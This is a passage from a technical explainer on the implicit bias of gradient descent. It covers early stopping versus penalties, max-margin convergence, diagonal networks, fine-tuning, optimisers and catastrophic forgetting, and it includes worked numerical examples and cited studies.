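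Stark and Steinberger prove a general version, for true weights that are random with equal variance in every direction. Gradient descent without a penalty never gets the error as low as the best penalty does, whatever the learning rate and number of steps, except in degenerate cases such as when all the nonzero singular values are equal. If the loss includes a penalty at least as strong as the best one, and gradient descent starts at zero with a small enough learning rate, the error falls at every step, so stopping early doesn't help. With a weaker penalty, it still does. In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 weights, Sonthalia and colleagues found that a weak penalty with a well-chosen stopping time did about as well as the best penalty run to convergence.

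The penalty's advantage over early stopping can be small. In the four-direction example with g² = 1, the best penalty gives an error of 2.50 and the best stopping time gives 2.51. The advantage also depends on the assumption about the true weights. Stark and Steinberger say that their results fail if, for example, the true weights line up with the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the start in the same example is wrong only in the strongest direction, with g² = 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the best stopping time gives an error of 0.127 and the best penalty gives 0.178. Early stopping does better here because it can close almost all of the gap in the strong direction before much noise enters through the others.

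Wu and colleagues show that this second effect can grow with the number of examples, n. In their setting, the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction falls off like i⁻ᵃ, and a number r describes how strongly the true weights are concentrated in the high-variance directions. When r is above 1, the error of the best penalty shrinks no faster than n to the power −2a/(1 + 2a), while the error of well-stopped gradient descent shrinks like n to the power −2ar/(1 + 2ar). For a = r = 2, the exponents are −0.80 and −0.89. The error of a tuned penalty can therefore exceed that of early stopping by a factor that grows without limit as n increases, while early stopping is never worse than the penalty by more than a constant factor.

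These comparisons assume perfect tuning, which requires knowing the noise level and how good the starting weights are. *Comparing Classes of Estimators* (Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini, 2021) instead compares the best of the first k steps of gradient descent with the best of k evenly spaced values of λ. It keeps the assumption that favours the penalty, that the true weights are spread evenly over directions. Even so, gradient descent could come closer to the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor when there was little noise and the variance of the inputs fell off slowly from one direction to the next. When the variance fell off quickly, the penalty could come closer by an arbitrarily large factor.

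### Choosing when to stop

The best stopping time for a single direction follows from the best fraction:

t = ln(1 + g²σ²/s²)/σ²

With g² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the formula gives stopping times of 2.4 for σ² = 1, 6.9 for σ² = 0.1 and 9.5 for σ² = 0.01. As a compromise, Sonthalia and colleagues propose putting the average of the nonzero σ² into the formula. In this example that gives a time of 4.2. The best single time is about 7.4, but stopping at 4.2 raises the error only slightly, from 2.51 to 2.58.

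Tests of the estimate used pixel data from 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR10 images, with labels generated from random true weights plus noise, under six learning-rate schedules. Without a penalty, the estimated stopping time was close to the best one for most schedules, and where it was not, the error was still nearly the same. Stopping early gave no benefit under a schedule that cut the learning rate by 1.75% at every step. The learning rates in such a schedule add up to a limited total however many steps are run, so the weights never get far in the weak directions.

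## When does the starting point decide the outcome differently?

The nearest-solution rule requires a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights, a model that is linear in its weights, and plain gradient steps. Changing any of these conditions changes how the starting weights affect the result. Most of the examples below reuse the training example with input (0.6, 0.8) and label 1, for which plain gradient descent on the squared loss takes a linear model from weights (2, 0) to (1.88, −0.16).

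### Classification: the start fades, but slowly

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, the model's output times the correct label (+1 or −1). A positive margin means a correct classification. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss and the weights grow forever. Only the direction of the weights matters for classification, because multiplying them by a positive number never changes the sign of an output.

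Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction separates the two classes by the largest gap. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows more slowly than log t for the rest, so the weights always converge in direction to ŵ. The theorem holds for any starting weights if the learning rate is small enough and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.

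Once an example's margin m is large, its contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ. An example with a margin of 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with a margin of 10. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, affect the direction of the weights. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the max-margin solution. The length of the weights grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks exponentially as they get longer.

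As in regression, training leaves the null-space part of w₀ unchanged, but here the row-space part outgrows it. Suppose we start at (2, 0) with the one training example and use the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which is easier to solve than the logistic loss. Under gradient flow, the null-space part keeps its length of 1.6, while the part along the input grows as ln(3.32 + t).

| Training time t | Loss | Length along the input | Angle from the max-margin direction |
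|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 53° |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.6 | 19° |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 6.6° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 3.3° |

Getting within 1° of the max-margin direction would take a training time of nearly 10⁴⁰, and the starting weights still decide some classifications. The max-margin direction assigns the new input (0.74, −0.68) to the negative class, but the trained model assigns it to the positive class until t is about 8.9 million. The model assigns (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the training input, to the positive class however long it trains.

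Soudry and colleagues proved that this is typical. For almost every dataset, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. They suggest this is why training often keeps improving a classifier after it has fitted all its training data. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, though most of the gain in validation error came in the first 400 epochs. Validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because longer weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. They recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop, since stopping on validation loss would have ended this run too early. The theorem doesn't cover networks with many trained layers, so the experiment is only an illustration.

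The max-margin result also depends on the tail of the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that it extends to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but fails for heavier tails. They also showed that, on the exponential loss, step sizes that grow as the gradient vanishes improve the convergence rate to log(t)/√t. In the example above, steps with a constant length of 0.1 would come within 1° of the max-margin direction after about 900 steps.

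### A linear model with squared weights

A diagonal linear network makes the same predictions as a linear model but has different trainable weights. Each coefficient βᵢ is the difference of two squares:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

Gradient descent changes u and v, but the prediction is still β·x. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) started every uᵢ and vᵢ at the same value α. The coefficients β then start at zero for any α, so changing α affects only the training.

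Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow, uᵢ changes at the rate −2uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate +2vᵢgᵢ. Both therefore grow or shrink exponentially, their product stays at α², and

βᵢ = −2α² sinh(4Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ is the total of gᵢ over time. The vector G lies in the row space, for the same reason that w − w₀ does in ordinary regression. The vector with entries arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) is a multiple of G, so it lies there too. That is the optimality condition for a different minimisation problem. If training reaches a perfect fit, it ends at the one that minimises

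Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α makes Q proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α goes to zero Q becomes proportional to the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are exactly zero.

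For the example (0.6, 0.8) with label 1, solving the equations gives these endpoints:

| Starting value α | Final coefficients |
|---|---|
| very large | (0.600, 0.800) |
| 1 | (0.596, 0.803) |
| 0.1 | (0.319, 1.011) |
| 0.01 | (0.112, 1.166) |
| 0.001 | (0.037, 1.222) |
| approaching 0 | (0, 1.25) |

The first row is the minimum-norm solution and the last is the sparse one. The second coefficient has a slightly larger input, so its u grows slightly faster. From a tiny start, u must grow many times over before it affects the prediction, and by then the difference in growth rate has put the second coefficient far ahead. The first coefficient still shrinks only like the square root of α, so getting it down to 0.001 would take an α of about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

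With many coefficients, the sparse limit can be much harder to reach. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the minimum-norm solution, but their guarantee for the sparse solution needs an α exponentially small in the number of coefficients. Training from a very small α is also slow, because the gradient vanishes at u = v = 0. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still generalises well.

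The choice of α matters most when few of the true coefficients are nonzero. If r of the d coefficients are nonzero, the sparse solution can recover them from about r log d examples, whereas the minimum-norm solution needs a number proportional to d. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, r log d is about 35.

In this model, the network does not end at the perfect fit nearest its starting point, whether distance is measured in β or in the trainable weights u and v. Woodworth and colleagues tested the rule for u and v by computing the penalty it would imply. That penalty has the same two limits as Q but a different shape in between, and it approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster as α shrinks.

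Deeper diagonal networks, with βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ and depth D ≥ 3, have the same two limits. They reach the sparse limit at much more moderate starting values, because the required α shrinks only polynomially.

When diagonal networks train on the exponential loss, endless training leads to the same kind of limit from every start, as it does in a linear classifier, but a large start delays it. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found that a depth-D network with starting scale α stops behaving like a linear model around its starting point once the loss falls to about exp(−αᴰ), up to constants in the exponent. Doubling α in a two-layer network therefore means the loss must have about four times as many leading zeros before the change begins. In simulations of tiny problems with moderate starts, some of the limiting behaviour appeared only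 at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The starting scale therefore still affects the classifier in any realistic run, although the theorem about endless training does not depend on it.

### The shape of the starting weights

The starting values can differ between coefficients. If uᵢ and vᵢ both start at αsᵢ, a large α makes the network minimise the sum of βᵢ²/sᵢ², which penalises coefficients with larger starting values less. When s₁ is twice s₂ in the example, a large α moves the endpoint from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.154, 0.385), and the network relies mostly on the smaller input. Woodworth and colleagues show that these differences have no effect in the limit of small α, where the endpoint is (0, 1.25) either way.

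The balance between layers is another aspect of shape. In an ordinary two-layer diagonal network, each coefficient is the product of an input weight and an output weight, and the squares are the special case in which the two are equal. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) allowed them to differ and found that the sum of the two squared starting weights, not their product, determines the penalty. Suppose the product is 0.01. If both weights start at 0.1, the example ends at (0.319, 1.011), as in the table. If one starts at 0.01 and the other at 1, it ends at (0.585, 0.811), close to the minimum-norm solution. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 coefficients, five of them nonzero, and 100 examples, lopsided starts led to solutions that were not sparse even at very small scales, and the test error was high.

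Networks in which every input connects to every hidden unit behave differently again. For a two-layer linear network of this kind with balanced layers, Azulay and colleagues proved that gradient flow ends at the perfect fit that minimises

‖w‖^(3/2) − (3/2) ‖w₀‖^(−1/2) (w₀·w)

where w is the combined weight vector that the two layers produce and w₀ is its starting value. Setting the derivative along the null space to zero gives a simple rule:

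Pw∞ = √(‖w∞‖/‖w₀‖) · Pw₀

In a plain linear model, training leaves the null-space part of the weights unchanged (Pw∞ = Pw₀). Here training rescales that part, even though the data contain no information about it, by the square root of the factor by which the whole vector's length changes. From (2, 0) the example ends at (1.82, −0.12), and the null-space part shrinks from 1.6 to 1.53. From (0.02, 0) it grows from 0.016 to 0.114, because the whole vector gets about 50 times longer. As the start approaches zero, the result still approaches the minimum-norm solution, because the rescaled part also shrinks to zero. If the output weight of a network with one hidden unit starts much larger than its input weights, the output weight barely moves, so the model is effectively linear and training again ends at the solution nearest the start.

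### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues training from the weights of a model that has already learned something else. Two 2026 papers analyse it in diagonal networks, and they differ in whether fine-tuning begins with the old model's predictions or with predictions reset to zero.

The old predictions remain in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. The network starts at nonzero coefficients β⁰, and the two layers are almost perfectly balanced. In the limit of perfect balance, the penalty for each coefficient is:

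- |βᵢ| if the pretrained coefficient was zero
- nothing if it was nonzero and the new one has the same sign or is zero
- 2|βᵢ| if the sign flips

The pretrained coefficients affect the outcome only through which ones were in use and their signs, because their sizes do not appear in the penalty. From a pretrained (2, 0), the example ends at (1.667, 0), because the first coefficient can change without penalty and can fit the label alone. From (−2, 0), it ends at (0, 1.25), the same as from a tiny start at zero, because a positive first coefficient would incur twice the penalty.

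This can save a lot of data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the labels contain no noise, and the true weight vector has s nonzero coefficients out of d. Let m be the number of those that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f the number of coefficients that it wrongly made nonzero. Fine-tuning then recovers the true weights, with high probability, once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

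s + f + m log d

For d = 10,000 and s = 50, a start with no information has m = 50, and the sum is about 510. If pretraining found 45 of the coefficients with the right signs and added no wrong ones, m is 5 and the sum is about 96. The actual reduction depends on how tight the bound is.

Noisy labels make early stopping necessary again. In the balanced limit, the network fits the data with the coefficients in use, stays there for a while, and then abruptly adds or drops some. The proposed stopping rule ends training when the next coefficient to enter has a gradient small enough to be noise. With enough examples, the stopped network contains every true coefficient and no new false ones. It may keep false ones inherited from pretraining, since they incur no penalty while they keep their sign. The number of examples required includes extra terms, m² + mf, which may come only from the method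 of proof.

In one simulation with 300 coefficients, 40 of them truly nonzero, and 220 examples, the test loss was lowest after 33 jumps. Continuing for 285 jumps made the loss more than 2,000 times higher and left 297 coefficients nonzero. Another simulation varied how many of 20 true coefficients pretraining had missed, with 200 trials at each setting. Fine-tuning usually recovered all 20 when few were missing, but its success rate dropped sharply as more were missing. The weighted Lasso, an explicit ℓ1 penalty that is lighter on the inherited coefficients, got worse more gradually. It ignores signs, so wrong signs from pretraining don't hurt it, and it can remove inherited mistakes. The guarantees for noisy labels apply only to the limiting path, not to networks with a measurable imbalance between layers.

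Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, reset the predictions to zero before fine-tuning. They keep the sizes of the pretrained first-layer weights and set the second layer to a chosen value. The endpoint then minimises the same kind of penalty as Q, but each coefficient has its own effective α, which depends on its pretrained value β_PT. If the second layer restarts at zero,

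αᵢ² = ½ c (1 + b) (1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²))

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and b measures the balance between the layers, from −1 (the second layer dominates) to 1 (the first does). With c = 0.001 and b = 0, a coefficient that pretraining set to 1 has an effective α of 0.71, and one that pretraining left at zero has 0.03. The implicit penalty for raising a coefficient from 0 to 1 during fine-tuning is about 13 times smaller for the former than for the latter. Unlike in the other paper, the sign of the pretrained coefficient makes no difference, because the reset removes it.

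Lowering the balance b from 0 to −0.99 divides every effective α by 10, which strengthens the preference for sparse solutions but weakens the advantage of previously used coefficients. Anguita and colleagues proved that no starting weights can give both in full. If the penalty grows like the p-th power of the new coefficient and falls like the q-th power of the pretrained one, then p − q is at least 1. A fully sparse preference has p = 1, which forces q to be 0, so pretraining has no effect on the penalty. Their formula for the test error, which they checked against networks with 5,000 inputs, favours reuse when both tasks need the same features. When the second task needs only a few of the old features, a compromise between sparsity and reuse does better.

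The idea was also tested on an image classifier. A ResNet-18 learned 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and was then fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of the pair. Scaling down everything except the last stage and the classification layer before pretraining, which corresponds to a negative b, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The ordering of the individual scales was not always consistent, but the inconsistencies were not statistically significant. Scaling up the whole network reduced accuracy. A negative b also generally helped small Transformers on modular arithmetic. These networks are nonlinear and the experiments did not control how much the tasks overlapped, so the results support the direction of the effect but not the formula.

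### Other optimisers measure distance differently

Some optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix D before taking a step, which is called preconditioning. If D is fixed and positive definite, each step is a combination of the vectors Dxᵢ instead of the inputs xᵢ. Repeating the earlier proof shows that training ends at the perfect fit that minimises

(w − w₀)ᵀ D⁻¹ (w − w₀)

This is still a distance from the starting weights, but it counts movement less in the directions where D makes steps longer. Azulay and colleagues describe the general version, in which D can change with the weights. If the inverse of D is the second derivative of some convex function, the endpoint minimises a generalised distance from the start, called a Bregman divergence. A diagonal network is an example, because its coefficients follow gradient flow with step sizes proportional to uᵢ² + vᵢ². With a large α those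 sums barely change, so D is nearly fixed.

Suppose D scales steps on the first weight by four times as much as on the second. The prediction on the training example must fall by 0.2, and the weights start at (2, 0). They move in the direction opposite to (2.4, 0.8) and end at (1.769, −0.077). In ordinary distance, this point is 0.243 from the start, while the endpoint of plain gradient descent is 0.2 away, but in the distance that D defines, this point is the closer of the two.

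Adam and AdaGrad, two widely used optimisers, divide each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. With a single training example, the inputs cancel out of this ratio, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Both weights therefore move by the same amount, and if training converges, it ends at (1.857, −0.143). Among the weights that fit the example exactly, these have the smallest maximum change from the starting point.

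The table shows how each method that started from (2, 0) treats the new input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the training input. The starting weights predict 1.6 for it.

| Training from (2, 0) to a perfect fit | Final weights | Prediction for (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, gradient descent | (1.880, −0.160) | 1.60 |
| Linear model, Adam or AdaGrad | (1.857, −0.143) | 1.57 |
| Two-layer linear network, balanced | (1.824, −0.118) | 1.53 |
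| Linear model, steps four times as long on weight 1 | (1.769, −0.077) | 1.46 |
| Diagonal network, balanced limit | (1.667, 0) | 1.33 |

Only gradient descent on the linear model leaves this prediction unchanged. If (0.8, −0.6) had been the input for an earlier task, each of the other methods would have caused some forgetting, even though the two inputs are orthogonal.

With several examples, adaptive optimisers follow no such simple rule, because their scaling depends on the whole history of gradients. Soudry and colleagues report that in classification the direction AdaGrad converges to can depend on the starting weights and the step size. They also trained a linear classifier with Adam on a small dataset in which one input was 20 times its original size. After two million epochs Adam had not reached the max-margin direction, unlike gradient descent with or without momentum. They note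 that for least squares, momentum and random sampling of examples do not change the endpoint.

### Large steps and sampling noise

Random sampling does change the endpoint of a diagonal network. The formula for Q relies on the product uᵢvᵢ staying constant, which is exact only for infinitely small steps. A real step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies their product by

1 − 4η²gᵢ²

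As long as 2ηgᵢ is between −1 and 1, the product shrinks at every step with a nonzero gradient. The product plays the role of α², so training gradually makes the network behave more like one that started with smaller weights.

SGD adds to this shrinkage. Suppose the gradient for some coefficient averages zero over the data, but single examples give gradients that alternate between +0.5 and −0.5. Full-batch gradient descent would not change the coefficient. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies both u and v by 0.99 every two steps, so a starting value of α = 1 shrinks to about 0.61 after 100 steps. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2021 that this randomness can be beneficial in diagonal networks.

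The shrinkage is uneven when the gradients differ in size, and this can cancel the benefit. In the two-coefficient example with α = 0.5, gradient flow ends at (0.558, 0.831). A single full-batch step with a learning rate of 0.5 fits the example exactly at (0.6, 0.8), which is less sparse. That step cuts the product from 0.25 to 0.16 for the first coefficient and to 0.09 for the second, so it penalises the second, which a sparse solution would keep. Sampling noise that is about equally strong on every coefficient lowers the scale without distorting the shape. When a perfect fit exists, the noise fades as the errors go to zero, so a run that converges slowly has more time to shrink the effective start.

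## What happens to a first task when a second is learned?

When a model learns a second task, gradient descent starts from weights that fit the first task and ends at the nearest weights that fit the second. Nothing in this procedure protects performance on the first task. How much the model forgets depends on how far the weights move and how much of that movement lies along the first task's inputs.

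### The second task as a projection

Suppose that training on each task runs until the fit is exact. If the tasks are jointly realisable, the labels y₂ equal X₂w*, and the earlier formula for the error that training leaves applies to task 2, with w₁ as the starting weights. Evron and colleagues use it in this form:

w₂ − w* = P₂(w₁ − w*)

Here P₂ is the projection P for task 2, so training removes the part of the current error that lies in task 2's row space. Task 1 did the same to the error of the starting weights, so w₁ − w* = P₁(w₀ − w*). Since y₁ = X₁w*, the loss on task 1 after both tasks is

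‖X₁w₂ − y₁‖² = ‖X₁P₂P₁(w₀ − w*)‖²

Forgetting, averaged over the two tasks, is half this loss.

After training on task 1, the remaining error in the weights lies entirely in that task's null space, where it does not affect the predictions for task 1. Training on task 2 removes part of this error, but what is left usually no longer lies in task 1's null space, so it affects those predictions. The starting weights matter only through P₁(w₀ − w*), the part of their error that task 1 cannot correct. If that part is zero, w₁ equals w* and training on task 2 changes nothing.

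A projection never lengthens a vector, so w₂ is at least as close to w* as w₁ was. The loss on task 1 can rise even though the weights have come closer to a solution of both tasks.

### The same forgetting in opposite directions

Suppose task 1 has one example, with input x₁ = (1, 0) and label 1. From w₀ = (0, 0), gradient descent ends at w₁ = (1, 0). Task 2 also has one example, with input x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a label that depends on w*.

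If w* = (1, 1), the label is 1.4. The current weights, w₁, predict 0.6, so the prediction must rise by 0.8. The shortest correction is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which leads to w₂ = (1.48, 0.64). The distance from the starting weights increases from 1 at w₁ to 1.61 at w₂.

If w* = (1, −1), the second task's label is −0.2, and the prediction must fall by 0.8. Training ends at w₂ = (0.52, −0.64), which is only 0.82 from the initial weights of (0, 0).

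The prediction for task 1 is now 1.48 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. Both miss the label by 0.48, so the loss on task 1 is 0.2304 in both cases. Forgetting is therefore not always a return to the starting weights.

In both cases the distance to w* falls from 1 to 0.6. Training on task 2 worsens the fit to the old example, but the expected squared error on new Gaussian inputs of the kind used earlier falls from 1 to 0.36.

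### When the weights do move back

There is a condition under which the second task does undo part of the first. Suppose that task 2's labels are exactly what the starting model would have predicted, so that y₂ = X₂w₀. This could happen if someone fine-tuned a model and then trained it further on answers from the original version. The starting weights now fit task 2 perfectly, so they can take the place of w* in the projection formula:

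w₂ − w₀ = P₂(w₁ − w₀)

Training on task 2 cannot increase the distance from the starting weights, and it reduces that distance unless training on task 1 left the predictions on task 2's inputs unchanged. This holds even if no single weight vector fits both tasks.

In the example, the starting weights are zero, so the label for task 2 is 0. Training on task 2 ends at (0.64, −0.48), a distance of 0.8 from the starting weights. The prediction for task 1 falls from 1 to 0.64, so the model loses 36% of what it learned on that example.

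For other labels, the change from the start has a second part:

w₂ − w₀ = P₂(w₁ − w₀) + X₂⁺(y₂ − X₂w₀)

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. In the example, the first contributes 0.64 and the second contributes the square of the new label.

| Label of task 2 | Weights after task 2 | Distance from the start | Loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | (1.48, 0.64) | 1.61 | 0.2304 |
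| 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.1296 |
| −0.2 | (0.52, −0.64) | 0.82 | 0.2304 |

If task 2 has one example, training on it leaves the weights closer to their starting values w₀ exactly when the new label is closer to the starting model's prediction than the prediction after task 1 is. Here that means a label between −0.6 and 0.6. Any movement back toward w₀ comes from the labels, because gradient descent does not store w₀ once task 1 has moved the weights.

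How much of the earlier change a task of this kind undoes depends on its inputs. If they are n random examples with no preferred direction, and the model has d weights, the second task undoes a fraction n/d of the change on average, because that is the average fraction in the row space of the inputs. With 20 examples and 100 weights, the average endpoint is 80% of the way from w₀ to w₁. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, the second task undoes only 0.1% of the change on average. The fraction can be much larger for real tasks, which can share many input directions. If task 2 repeats the inputs of task 1 with the starting model's outputs as labels, it undoes the whole change.

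### The angle between the tasks

The two inputs in the example meet at an angle θ of 53°, whose cosine is 0.6. When each task has one input of length 1, the loss on task 1 is

(residual × cos θ)²

where the residual is the gap between task 2's label and the prediction of w₁. The correction has the length of the residual and points along x₂, and a fraction cos θ of it falls along x₁.

For jointly realisable tasks, the residual also depends on the angle. The weight error left after task 1 is perpendicular to x₁. If it has length g, the residual is g sin θ, and the loss on task 1 is g² sin²θ cos²θ, which equals (g²/4) sin²(2θ). Forgetting is small when the inputs are nearly parallel, because fitting the first task leaves little error on the second, and when they are nearly perpendicular, because the correction barely changes the output on the first. The loss is largest at 45°, where it equals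 g²/4.

Tasks with several examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one task's row space and a unit vector in the other's. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, suppose task 1 has inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and task 2 has inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The row spaces are two planes that share the first axis, so the principal angles are 0° and 53°, and only the 53° angle can cause forgetting.

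Evron and colleagues proved that the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle between the two tasks' row spaces is 0° or 90°. This includes the case where one row space contains the other. If task 1's row space contains task 2's, the model already fits task 2 after learning task 1. If task 2's contains task 1's, a perfect fit to task 2 also determines the predictions for task 1.

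For other angles, they bound the loss in the worst case. They assume that training starts at zero, that w* has length at most 1, and that no singular value of the data exceeds 1. After one pass through both tasks, the loss on task 1 is then at most the largest value of sin²θ cos²θ over the principal angles, which is never more than 1/4. For some labels, the loss equals that largest value if all the nonzero singular values of task 1 equal 1. Training on the same tasks repeatedly changes which angles cause more forgetting.

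### Why an earlier analysis blamed similar tasks

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, concluded that forgetting gets worse as two tasks align. They studied very wide networks, which behave like linear models in a fixed set of features, so their results also apply to linear regression. For two tasks and no weight decay, their exact expression for forgetting matches the projection formula except for the factor of ½.

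The disagreement starts with a simpler upper bound they derived from it. The bound is the product of the largest squared singular value of task 1, the squared cosine of the smallest principal angle, and the squared length of the correction that task 2 requires. Since the cosine grows as the angle shrinks, they took alignment to be a risk.

Using only the smallest angle can make the bound very loose. In an example from Evron and colleagues, task 1 has the input (1, 0, 0, 0), and task 2 has the inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). All the labels are 0.707. After task 1, the weights already fit the shared input, and the correction for the other input is perpendicular to the shared one, so the model forgets nothing. The bound still allows a loss of 0.5 on task 1, because the smallest angle is 0° and the correction has squared length 0.5.

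Looseness in the bound can't be the whole explanation, because with one example per task there is only one angle and the bound is exact. The remaining difference is how the residual changes as the tasks become more alike. Doan and colleagues treat the residual as a separate factor and note that there is no forgetting when it is zero. If the tasks share a solution of limited length, the residual must shrink as the inputs align, but it doesn't have to if the labels conflict.

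The next table applies the one-example formula to different labels. Task 1 has label 1, training starts at zero, and each entry is the loss on task 1 after training on task 2.

| How task 2 gets its label | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared w*, with g = 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Same label as task 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Starting model's output, 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
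| Opposite label, −1 | 4 | 2.61 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0 |

Doan and colleagues' conclusion is right for the last two rows, where similar inputs have conflicting labels. It does not contradict the 45° result, because the worst-case bound of 1/4 assumes that the shared w* has length at most 1. In these two rows, a shared w* exists at any angle above 0°, but its length grows without limit as the inputs align.

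The formula also explains why some methods for preventing forgetting work. Orthogonal gradient descent, one of the methods that Doan and colleagues analyse, stores feature vectors from earlier tasks and removes any component along them from each new step. In the example with w* = (1, 1), the step for task 2 can change only the second weight, so training ends at (1, 1), which fits both tasks. The drawback is that storing the earlier tasks' feature vectors takes memory.

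### Tasks with different teachers

Two tasks may also differ in the rule that generates their labels. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives each task its own true weight vector, w₁* or w₂*. The inputs are Gaussian with independent entries, and each task has n examples. Training starts with all weights at zero and fits each task exactly.

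The error on task 1 is measured on new inputs, as ‖w − w₁*‖². Forgetting is the rise in this error during task 2, so it can be negative even though the model fits each task's training data exactly.

Without noise in the labels, their result for two tasks amounts to a weighted average:

error on task 1 after task 2 = (1 − n/d) × (error after task 1) + (n/d) × ‖w₂* − w₁*‖²

The random inputs of task 2 span a fraction n/d of the dimensions of weight space. Training makes the weights match the second teacher in those directions and leaves their error relative to the first teacher unchanged in the rest. On average, forgetting is positive if the second teacher is farther from the first than the weights were after task 1.

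Suppose that each task has 20 examples and both teachers have length 1. After task 1, the error is 0.80 in a model with 100 weights and 0.98 in a model with 1,000. After task 2 it is:

| Second teacher | Squared distance between teachers | Error on task 1, 100 weights | Error on task 1, 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0 | 0.64 | 0.960 |
| At an angle of 53° to it | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.976 |
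| Perpendicular to it | 2 | 1.04 | 1.000 |
| Opposite to it | 4 | 1.44 | 1.040 |

With 100 weights, learning a second task from the same teacher lowers the error on the first by 0.16. Learning one from a perpendicular teacher raises it by 0.24, to slightly above the 1.00 of an untrained model. Label noise of variance s² adds 0.20 s² to the forgetting, because fitting the second task perfectly brings in new noise and removes only part of the old.

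If there are more examples than weights, the second task has a single best solution, which doesn't depend on the weights learned in task 1. Lin and colleagues show that forgetting then equals the full squared distance between the teachers, which is 2 for perpendicular teachers of length 1. In an overparameterised model, task 2 overwrites only part of the weights.

For this reason forgetting goes to zero as the number of weights grows, and Lin and colleagues list this among the benefits of overparameterisation. But the table shows that with 1,000 weights and 20 examples, the model has hardly learned task 1, so it has little to forget. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they point out that, in the limit, the model in Lin and colleagues' analysis does no better than one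 that always predicts zero.

The distance between teachers and the angle between inputs measure different kinds of similarity. In the Gaussian model, every pair of tasks has the same average input overlap and only the teachers vary, and more similar teachers always mean less forgetting across two tasks. In the angle result, both tasks share a solution and only the inputs vary, and forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles.

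Lin and colleagues try to connect the two by taking "intermediate" similarity to mean that the teachers use the same features in opposite ways. Opposed teachers do cause the most forgetting in their formula, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also cites a 2025 analysis in which tasks with opposite signal directions were the most harmful. But opposition does not explain the peak at 45°, where the correction can point either way with the same result, as it did for w* = (1, 1) and w* = (1, −1).

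*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives upper bounds on forgetting in online continual learning, and a less similar task never lowers these bounds. Actual forgetting could still peak at intermediate similarity and then fall as tasks become less similar, because an upper bound only limits how large forgetting can be. In the paper's experiment, forgetting rose as a later task shared fewer classes with the first, although four other tasks came in between.

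### Does a larger model forget less?

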